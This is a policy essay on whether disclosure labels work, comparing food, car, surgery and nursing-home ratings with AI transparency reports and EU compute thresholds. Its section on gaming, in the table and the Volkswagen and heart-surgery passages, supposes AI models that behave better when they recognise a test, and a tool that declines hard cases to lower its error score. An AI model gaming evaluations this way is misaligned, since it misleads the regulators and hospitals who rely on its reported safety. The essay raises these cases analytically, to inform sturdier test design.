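*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt that the grade cards in Los Angeles also reduced illness across the rest of southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. The decline began in 1994, four years before the cards. A spillover should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but the apparent effect was the same size everywhere in the first quarter of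 1998. Most restaurants in Los Angeles had no card for most of that quarter, because inspectors had not yet reached them.

The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them or offer evidence against them. But Jin and Leslie had raised a doubt about the scores. After the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, most likely because inspectors were overlooking a violation to avoid giving a B. The fall in hospital admissions was therefore important evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Without it, there is good evidence that diners responded to the posted grades and that scores rose, but little that fewer people became ill.

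By the time of the re-analysis, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Nobody had re-examined the finding for almost 15 years, partly because hospital data are hard to get.

It will be even harder to measure whether an AI label reduces harm than whether restaurant grades reduce food poisoning. Los Angeles County has more than 20,000 restaurants, but Jin and Leslie's data show only 309 to 431 hospital admissions for food poisoning there a year. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect among so few cases. Catastrophic AI accidents are far rarer than food poisoning, so a regulator may never be able to measure a label's effect on them. A regulator could measure the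 effect on common harms, such as errors in discharge letters, but only if somebody starts counting them several years before the label is introduced.

### What food labels changed

The evidence on food labels covers many more places. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries, with about two million observations. The studies covered voluntary and mandatory labels on packages and menus.

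| What changed | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options consumed | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

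The first four rows describe consumers and the last two describe manufacturers. Consumers made modest but useful changes to what they ate. The largest change by far was in manufacturers' recipes. US companies had to list trans fat on packages from January 2006, and *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality* describes substantial reformulation of packaged foods afterwards.

Sodium allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers looked at both products and diets. Manufacturers put less sodium in their products, but labels did not significantly change how much people consumed, according to the World Obesity Federation's summary of the study. Labels also made no significant difference to how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grains people ate.

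So sellers may respond more than buyers. There are only three or four results per nutrient, and the trans fat figure is hard to attribute to the label alone because public education campaigns ran at the same time. But a larger response from sellers makes sense, because a manufacturer sells one recipe to millions of people. If a small minority of them read labels, or a newspaper prints a table of the worst products, changing the recipe may be profitable. Everyone who buys the product then benefits, including people who never read the label.

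Some companies change recipes before shoppers see the label. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 studies of how manufacturers react to labels on the front of packages. In Belgium, companies cut sodium in breakfast cereals by 20% and sugar by 5% in anticipation of a label, but in Chile, companies changed little until the labeling law took effect.

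Like a food manufacturer, a frontier AI developer sells much the same product to thousands of customers. If it halved the rate of made-up drug doses in its model's output, every hospital using the model would benefit, even if nobody there had read the disclosure. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Food companies could replace trans fat with ingredients they already knew how to use, but nobody has a ready substitute for whatever causes a language model to produce made-up doses. Trans fat is also harmful in itself, so a lower figure on the label means the food contains less of something harmful. Many of the facts an AI developer could report are proxies, and improving a proxy may not make anyone safer.

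### Warnings, colours and bare numbers

A label can give only a figure, such as "sodium: 900 mg", and leave the reader to judge it, or it can include a judgement, such as a red light, a star rating or a warning. Nutrition researchers call labels that include a judgement interpretive. An interpretive label can rate each fact separately instead of combining them into one grade. For example, a traffic-light label can give sodium and sugar separate colours.

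Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that manufacturers changed their recipes more often in response to interpretive labels, such as traffic lights, than to labels with only numbers. Two studies of number-only labels found no change in recipes. A third compared numerical labels with traffic lights in Britain and found a consistent reduction in sodium only in the products with traffic lights. Nearly all the studies of interpretive labels found some change, although it was often small. For example, sodium fell by at most 5% under the star ratings used in Australia and New Zealand.

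This does not prove that colours work better than numbers, because all the numerical labels in the review were voluntary, they came from only two countries, and food companies had designed most of them. The strongest results for interpretive labels came from Chile, where the labels were compulsory. Shangguan and colleagues compared label types across their 60 studies and found no significant difference between them, or between voluntary and compulsory schemes. But they searched for studies in 2014, two years before Chile's law took effect.

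There is better evidence that voluntary interpretive labels leave many products unlabelled. In the schemes reviewed, companies put them on fewer than 35% of products, mostly the healthier ones. In one Australian sample from 2017, 24% of products carried a star rating, and about three-quarters of those had high scores. If shoppers had assumed that unlabelled products were bad, as the unravelling argument requires, the makers of those products should have had more reason to add the stars.

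Chile's food labeling law is the most ambitious test of mandatory labels. Since 2016, it has required black octagonal warnings on packaged foods that exceed set limits for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or energy. The government tightened the limits in stages. For each 100 grams of solid food, the sugar limit fell from 22.5 grams to 10, and the sodium limit fell from 800 milligrams to 400.

Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, applied the final, strictest limits of Chile's labeling law to the best-selling products in Santiago's supermarkets, both before and after the law took effect. The share that exceeded at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in 2020. The share of breakfast cereals over the sugar limit fell by 40 percentage points, while the share of candies, which are difficult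 to make without sugar, hardly changed.

Products that carried the warnings also faced restrictions on marketing to children and a ban on sale in schools, so manufacturers had much more to gain from getting below the limit than avoiding a label. The study had no comparison country, and Rebolledo and colleagues say it cannot establish cause. Still, they used the same standard throughout while the legal limits changed, which let them measure progress in a way that few AI disclosures would permit.

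For AI, a number alone may mean little to many readers. If a hospital learns that a model invented a dose in 12 of 10,000 test letters, a comparison with other models or with human doctors would help it judge whether that is good. An interpretive label requires somebody to decide what counts as "high". Chile could base its limits on nutrients that scientists had studied for decades, but nobody has comparable evidence on how much harm to expect from a given rate of invented doses in a test. A threshold can also lead sellers to improve only enough to meet it. In one study of Chilean cereals in the review, most of the reformulated products ended up just under the limit.

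### New York's salt shaker

A simple warning is not enough by itself. Since 2016, New York City has enforced a rule requiring chain restaurants to print a salt-shaker icon beside any menu item with at least 2,300 milligrams of sodium, the recommended daily limit. They must also display a statement explaining the icon and the health risks of salt.

Sisti, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Sodium content of menu items in New York City chain restaurants*, photographed the menus of 13 chains before the city began enforcing its sodium warning icon rule and again less than a year after. The share of items that needed the icon was 18.7% before and 20.5% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Average sodium did not change either. New menu items were, if anything, more likely to need the icon than the items they replaced.

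The second visit may have come too early, as recipes can take years to change. But the rule also gave restaurants little reason to change them. Most of the chains had one national menu and would have had to change it for one city, where the fine for leaving out the icon was $200. The threshold was also hard to meet for many dishes. The average combination meal at the sit-down chains contained about 3,000 milligrams of sodium, so a restaurant would have had to remove almost a quarter of it to lose the icon, and a meal with a tenth less sodium would still have kept it.

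That last problem could easily recur with AI. If a label only states whether a model is above or below a danger threshold, a developer whose model is far above it has no reason to make a partial improvement. Reporting the model's measured risk next to the warning would reward smaller improvements.

### The case that people ignore labels

Perhaps the restaurants did nothing because their customers didn't react. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of compulsory disclosure, which they have called a "spectacular failure". Their case is familiar from everyday life, where people scroll past terms of service, sign mortgage papers unread and throw away the leaflet in the medicine box. Each disclosure may be reasonable by itself, but nobody has time to read them all.

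Prasad, Jasek and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants*, studied whether New York's icon changed what diners bought. They asked people leaving four chains for their receipts, before and after enforcement began, and did the same in Yonkers, a neighbouring city without the rule. At New York's sit-down restaurants, the share of customers who bought at least one high-sodium item fell from 67% to 65%. In Yonkers it rose from 59% to 62%. The difference between the two cities' changes was not statistically significant at either sit-down or fast-food restaurants.

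Some results don't fit the critics' case. The average sodium in a sit-down meal fell by 524 milligrams more in New York than in Yonkers, a significant difference. But New York's customers had started from a much higher level for unexplained reasons, and their calories also fell faster, even though both cities already had calorie labels. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect on high-sodium orders. Most people who would have ordered a very salty dish probably still ordered one.

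A study of report cards for American nursing homes found that patients chose better-rated homes, but that the effect was "minimal", as Ho and colleagues note. Choosing a nursing home is an important decision, so high stakes do not guarantee that people will use a rating.

According to *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), Ben-Shahar and Schneider saw restaurant grades as a rare success for disclosure and a model for better rules. They later questioned how much illness had fallen, and the re-analysis suggests they were right to. Their general claim still goes too far, because it is about whether people read disclosures, and the trans fat and Chilean results suggest that a label can change a product even when most people don't read it.

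### Conditions for success

The influential book *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, argues that to work, a disclosure should be embedded in decisions people already make. Users need the fact when they are choosing, in a form they can act on, and sellers need to notice how users respond and have a reason to react. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions. Diners see it before they enter and can go elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost business.

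Restaurant grades were the leading example for these conditions, and Ho and colleagues point out that the evidence on grades came exclusively from Los Angeles. The illness finding was therefore used to support much more than restaurant policy, including these conditions. The conditions still have support without it, because they depend most on the finding that revenue followed the grades, which nobody has overturned. But they are better treated as a sensible hypothesis than as tested guidance.

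Other labels give the hypothesis mixed support. New York's icon appeared at the moment of choice, and diners could act on it by ordering something else. If few did, restaurants had little response to notice, which fits the hypothesis. The Belgian cereal makers fit it less well because they changed their recipes before shoppers could respond. Sellers seem to react to what they expect buyers, journalists or regulators to do, so the third condition should probably include expected responses.

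Current AI disclosures meet these conditions poorly. Developers publish California transparency reports on their websites when they release a model. The hospital may choose a year later, from finished products whose suppliers have already picked the model. The reports' summaries of catastrophic risk give the hospital little to act on. If the hospital rejects a product because the model invents doses, the supplier loses the sale, and the developer may never learn the reason.

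Unlike a restaurant customer, a hospital also has procurement staff, months to decide and a contract to negotiate, so it could use a page of figures that would be useless on a menu. It could also write a standard fact into its requirements, for instance by refusing any product above a certain rate of invented doses, which every bidder would notice. But expertise and time do not help much if vendors leave out the facts, as most did in Kuehnert and colleagues' study of government fact sheets.

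Hospitals have little reason to act on dangers to strangers, so a developer would respond to a label about those dangers only if it expected someone else to react, such as a regulator that can restrict the model or an insurer that can raise the developer's premium. For these facts, the decision that matters is the regulator's, which may have to come before the model goes on sale.

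## How have companies gamed the numbers on labels?

Labels can lead sellers to change their products, because sellers want better numbers. But there is often a cheaper way to get a better number than improving the product. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

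Companies have gamed published numbers in at least five ways, and an AI developer could do something similar in each case.

| Way of gaming | Example | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the test object | European fuel ratings | Train the model on the test questions, or submit a version that customers never get |
| Detecting the test | Volkswagen's diesel software | Release a model that behaves better when it recognises a test |
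| Choosing the cases | Report cards on heart surgery | Leave the hardest requests out of the count |
| Exploiting the gap between test and use | Tar and nicotine figures | Test single questions when customers have long conversations |
| Reporting one's own figures | Staffing in nursing homes | Publish scores that nobody else can check |

### European fuel ratings

Before 2007, a European car's fuel rating appeared on a compulsory label and in advertisements, but no regulation or tax depended directly on it. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, calculated from the same laboratory test as the fuel rating. Enforcement began in 2012. No carmaker met the limit at the time of the announcement, and without changes to their cars they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per vehicle. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began to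 base car taxes on emissions ratings.

In the test, a professional driver ran the car on a kind of treadmill through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations. Testers captured the exhaust with instruments and used it to calculate how much fuel the car had burned. A second test, in which the car coasted, measured its aerodynamics. Outside firms did the testing, but the carmakers paid them.

The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from modifying the test car. According to press and industry accounts, carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine for the exact speeds in the test. The equivalent American rules were much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

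Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought between 2004 and 2015. The drivers, mostly in company cars, paid with a fuel card and typed in their mileage at each visit. Dividing the litres bought by the distance since the last visit gives the car's consumption on the road. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million fill-ups from more than 250,000 drivers. They defined the gap for each car as

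(road consumption − official rating) ÷ official rating.

The gap between rated and actual fuel consumption was around 12% for the oldest car models in the data and almost 55% for those released in 2014. It widened for all ten of the most common brands. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the gains in rated fuel economy since the policies began were false.

When the gap between rated and actual fuel use widens from one car model to the next, the ratings overstate the fuel savings. Suppose a car is rated at 6.0 litres per 100 km and uses 6.6 on the road, while its replacement is rated at 4.5 and uses 6.1. The rating falls by 1.5 litres per 100 km, but actual use falls by only 0.5.

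1. The rated gain is (6.0 − 4.5) ÷ 6.0, or 25%.
2. The real gain is (6.6 − 6.1) ÷ 6.6, or about 8%.
3. Only 8 of the 25 percentage points are real, so roughly 70% of the improvement is false.

People who don't pay for their own fuel may drive less carefully, but that would not explain why the gap between official and actual fuel use grew. Reynaert and Sallee also checked for changes in traffic, fuel prices and the mix of models. They call the evidence suggestive because the rule covered every carmaker, so there was no unaffected group to compare. But the timing is consistent with gaming, and they cite a study that found gaming in Japan, where the standard has steps, by comparing cars on either side of a step. German drivers who log their fuel use online show a similar pattern. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), a report from the clean-transport research group ICCT, found that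 official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by 5.8%.

Carmakers gamed their ratings by similar amounts, and the gap between rated and actual fuel use hardly became more varied among cars of the same year. The label was therefore probably about as useful as before for choosing between two 2014 models, but much worse for predicting a fuel bill, comparing a new car with an old one, or judging whether a carmaker had met the EU's limit. If all AI developers inflated a safety score equally, a hospital could still pick the better model, but a regulator using a fixed threshold would approve models it should have rejected.

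### Who gains from a false rating

Car buyers may have gained from the false ratings. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a rule that made each carmaker cut its average rated consumption by 5%. A carmaker that complies honestly has to change its prices to steer customers towards efficient cars, which makes many cars more expensive. If all carmakers achieve the full 5% by gaming the ratings instead, they can avoid those price rises. Buyers who believe the false ratings lose about €17 per household by choosing cars that suit their needs less well, but they gain about €232 from lower prices, which leaves them €215 better off than under honest compliance. The public loses, because average emissions per car are about 6% higher and people buy more cars.

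This result depends on honest compliance being expensive. When the researchers assumed that fuel-saving technology was cheap enough to pay for itself, gaming left buyers about €375 per household worse off. Gaming also hurt buyers when there was no rule to avoid, because it let sellers charge more for the same car.

A regulator can't count on customers to complain when a developer exaggerates its safeguards against bioweapons. If the developer passes on some of the savings, a hospital that buys the model pays less, while other people bear the risk.

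Honest companies also come under pressure. In the simulations, a carmaker that gamed alone raised its profits by 20% without a rule and by 38% with one, before subtracting the costs of gaming. A carmaker that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 10% of its profits without a rule and 16% with one.

### A new test and a meter in the car

In 2017, the EU began replacing the laboratory test with one closer to normal driving. Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and mileage.

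The new test helped narrow the gap. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest report in the ICCT's series, puts the gap's peak at around 37%, for cars registered in 2016. That estimate is lower than the Dutch one, and earlier ICCT work relied mainly on drivers' own reports. Meter data from about 8 million combustion and ordinary hybrid cars show a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. A steady gap of that size might only mean the test is gentler than real driving.

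Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, are a much worse case. Their average emissions on the road in 2023 were about five times the official figure, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on electricity far more than they do. In 2024 data they were six times the official figure, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* by T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. The EU corrected the assumption in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

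The meters have made the problem visible, but official values still decide whether a carmaker meets its target. Excluding zero-emission cars, official average emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 1%. The European Commission has to assess whether it could use the meter data to adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 onward.

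### Volkswagen's diesel software

A car's software can easily detect a laboratory test, because the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that checked the steering, the speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software switched on the full controls for nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that damage the lungs. On the road it cut the controls back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

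The cars tested in the laboratory were the same as those on sale, so a rule against modified test cars would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen diesels emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults and updated the software. It admitted the deception only after regulators found that the updated cars still polluted too much and refused to approve the next year's models.

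Since 2017 the EU has also required road tests for nitrogen oxides on new models. Traffic, weather and hills make a road test harder for a car's software to recognise, but also harder to repeat exactly. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for less precise measurement. A regulator that varies an AI test to make it less predictable will have to accept some of the same imprecision. It may need to vary the test even when the developer is honest, because AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

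Volkswagen was punished heavily for its software, while the carmakers that taped up their test cars mostly went unpunished. One difference is that the software was illegal and much of the test preparation was not. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that carmakers also felt safe because their competitors were gaming the fuel test too. American regulators could force one company's diesels off the market, but they could hardly have done the same to most new cars.

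### Report cards on heart surgery

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Sicker patients are more likely to die, so both states used risk adjustment, which accounts for differences in patients' recorded health.

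Risk adjustment can't account for anything missing from the records. Two patients may both have diabetes on file, but a surgeon who examines them may see that one is much sicker. Turning that patient away improves the surgeon's score. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, so a cautious surgeon still has a reason to avoid risky patients. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

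Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this selection in the records of older Americans from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the year before admission. After the report cards appeared, that spending fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, relative to other states. It did not fall among heart attack patients, who arrive as emergencies and are much harder to turn away.

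The change harmed the sickest patients. Among people who had a heart attack and had also been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, compared with an overall rate of about 9%. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

A reader of the report cards would have seen none of this. Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had taken similar falls as a sign of better care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute this one to the healthier mix of patients. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, where care may be better. The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, which is probably too short for weak surgeons to give up the operation or for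 others to improve.

Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on all patients who arrive with an illness, instead of just those who have an operation. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on, but they have little control over who has a heart attack nearby. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that hospitals in those states were selecting patients. This finding is only mildly encouraging, because those report cards used cruder records and may have had little effect at all.

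Keeping the scores private might also reduce selection, but it might prevent improvements in quality too. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from two studies that report cards affect which patients surgeons choose, and improve quality, only when they are public.

A tool that writes discharge letters could improve its score in the same way as the surgeons. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have complicated histories. The tool makes 45 serious errors in the 9,000 simple letters and 55 in the complicated ones, an error rate of 1%. If the supplier makes the tool decline the complicated cases, the rate falls to 0.5%, but the letters are no better, and doctors must now write the 1,000 complicated ones. A standard could prevent this by requiring the supplier to report results for every letter requested and count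 refusals separately.

### Tar and nicotine figures

From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar and nicotine with a smoking machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Cigarette companies put the results in their advertisements. They also made cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke.

The holes stayed open in the machine, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. They also took bigger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to. Martin Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2001, from saliva samples, that English smokers of the lowest-yield brands took in about eight times as much nicotine per cigarette as the machine had measured. Smokers of the strongest brands took in only slightly more than smokers of the weakest. Internal documents showed that the companies had known for decades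 that smokers compensated this way.

Average tar yields in the United States fell by about two-thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in cigarette design had substantially reduced disease.

A better machine could not fully solve the problem, because smokers adjust how they smoke to suit the cigarette. Canada tried printing a second set of figures from a machine that puffed harder with the holes blocked, but in 2011 it decided to replace the numbers with written statements. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and a law passed the next year banned words such as "light" and "mild" on American cigarettes. The EU removed the figures from packs in 2016, but it still uses machines to enforce maximum yields.

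Abandoning the number was right, because smokers who switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting were worse off for believing it. People may also adjust to safer AI. If a hospital learns that its model rarely invents drug doses, doctors may read the letters it drafts less carefully, and patients would benefit less than the lower error rate suggests. That would be a reason to measure errors in the letters the hospital sends as well as in the model's drafts.

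### Staffing in nursing homes

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. An inspection sets the starting score. According to Brookings (2016), a home then gained a star if it had five stars in a self-reported category, such as staffing or quality of care, and lost a star if it had only one. *Five star ratings for sub par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal) points out that a home with three stars from the inspectors could reach five through the figures it reported itself.

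A study of California nursing homes suggests that some inflated their figures. Homes with more to gain financially reported better scores, but those scores did not match the inspectors' ratings in the same year or the next. Patients' complaints followed the inspectors' ratings rather than the overall star ratings. According to Brookings, the study estimated that 6% to 12% of the homes likely inflated their scores.

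The government then replaced the homes' own staffing figures with payroll data, which it had collected since 2016. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that researchers examined a year of these records for 15,399 homes and found that seven in ten had reported more staff than could be verified from payroll data. Not all of those homes had lied, because the old figures covered only the two weeks before an inspection, and a home could bring in extra staff for that period and report them accurately. The payroll data cover every day, and Claims Journal (2019) reports that they revealed low staffing at weekends.

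In July 2018, Medicare gave 1,387 of 15,616 nursing homes its lowest staffing rating, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. They received it because they had too many days without a registered nurse, sent data Medicare could not verify, or sent no data. Since missing data led to the lowest rating, homes no longer gained an advantage by withholding it.

The payroll records corrected only the staffing figures. David Grabowski, one of the researchers who analysed them, warned that other self-reported measures, such as pressure ulcers and pain, might have similar problems and called for more audits. Payroll is unusually good evidence because a home uses it to pay its staff, and false entries would cause trouble with employees and the tax office. AI developers have comparable records for some facts. Computing bills could help confirm how much computing a developer used to train a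 model, and usage logs could show how many people use it. Neither would show how often the model makes up a dose.

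## How much does training compute say about risk?

Training compute is easier to prove than most facts about a model, and lawmakers use it to decide which models need extra attention. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a tenth of the one in the three American state laws.

### Two ways to count it

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

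*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those *P* includes only the active parameters.

If a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold. Training the same model on half as many tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

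The developer can also start from its chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is the top speed of each chip and *U* is the share of that speed the chips achieved. If the developer ran 10,000 chips for 35 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed, the answer is again about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

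In practice the two methods rarely agree so well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared them on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean.

The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer whose true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵ could report 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is within the margin but below the 10²⁵ threshold. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing models that differ by a factor of ten or more, but the two significant figures on the EU's form suggest more precision than the methods can give.

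### What to include

Both calculations are simple for one long training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. They train models on synthetic data written by other models, use distillation to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and build new models from the parameters of old ones. A rule for counting compute must specify whether and how to count the compute used in each of these methods.

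| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Proposal by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters, including in reinforcement learning | Include | Include |
| Generating synthetic data | Include, unless the data are public | Mostly leave out, because other models could reuse the data |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Leave out | Leave out, if that model stays fixed |
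| Training existing models whose parameters go into the new one | Include | Depends on how the developer combines them |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task can take far more computation than the adjustments made to the model afterward. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each practice move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the adjustments would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the practice moves. The Commission's general rule also suggests counting them, because it includes all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

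Distillation can give a capable model a low compute figure. If a developer trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and a student with 5 × 10²⁴, the student's official figure is half the EU's threshold, even though its teacher used ten times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

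The rules differ most for models built from other models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one large model that uses a few of them at a time. The Commission would add the ten figures and get 10²⁶ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would use only the largest figure, 10²⁵. Both rules are defensible, but their results differ by much more than any likely measurement error, so compute figures are comparable only if everyone follows the same rule.

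Any rule also gives developers a reason to move computation into whatever it leaves out, as Erben and colleagues warn. A low figure doesn't prove that a developer did this to avoid the rule, because developers may also distill models to make them cheaper to run.

Most companies that adapt another company's model use too little compute to take on a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties apply only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A supplier that adapts it to write discharge letters would use far less, so it would not take on the duties even if its changes made the model less safe.

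### The case for using compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute. Training compute is a single number that a developer can calculate cheaply. The developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release, when nobody has yet had a chance to test the finished model or count its users. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can partly check it. Because computation costs money, the burden of a compute threshold falls mostly on the richest developers.

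Compute also broadly tracks capability. Models trained with more compute predict the next token better, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on other tasks. Erben, Heim and colleagues add that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and is not a reliable guide to any single task. A regulator could reasonably expect a model trained with a hundred times the compute to be more capable overall, but could not infer how much it knows about making toxins.

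Training compute is a weaker guide to risk than to capability. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to be more dangerous if misused and to have more users who depend on them. But they call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities", and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They want regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine, and to base decisions about safeguards on the results.

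EU law roughly follows this plan. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in this group, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

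### Hooker's case against it

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that this approach would probably fail. Several later works take up her argument, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Erben and colleagues reply to each of Hooker's main objections to compute thresholds. Hooker argues that small models often outperform larger ones, because developers keep finding better data and training methods, and that nobody has given a clear scientific reason for setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Hooker also objects that the laws don't specify how to count computation for newer kinds of model, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date.

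In reply, Erben and colleagues accept that small models will catch up, but point out that the Commission can designate them individually. They agree that the thresholds need better justification and regular updates, and they propose counting rules. Their main defence is that a threshold only has to identify the most advanced models at a given time. This answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, but only if the most advanced models still tend to be the ones trained with the most compute.

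Recent changes in training have made training compute a less certain guide to capability. An article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and Epoch AI is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Part of the gain also came from the longer reasoning. Still, the example suggests that two models with almost the same training compute can differ greatly in capability.

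DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has disclosed more about its training. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the initial training. Gains like this depend on a strong starting model, so large training runs still matter. But a single total for both kinds of training doesn't show how much more some operations contribute than others.

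### Trading training for inference

A model can also improve without further training. It often scores higher when it uses more inference compute, either to reason for longer or to attempt a problem many times and pick the best answer. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warned that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. A threshold that included inference would be hard to apply, because total compute would depend on how each customer used the model.

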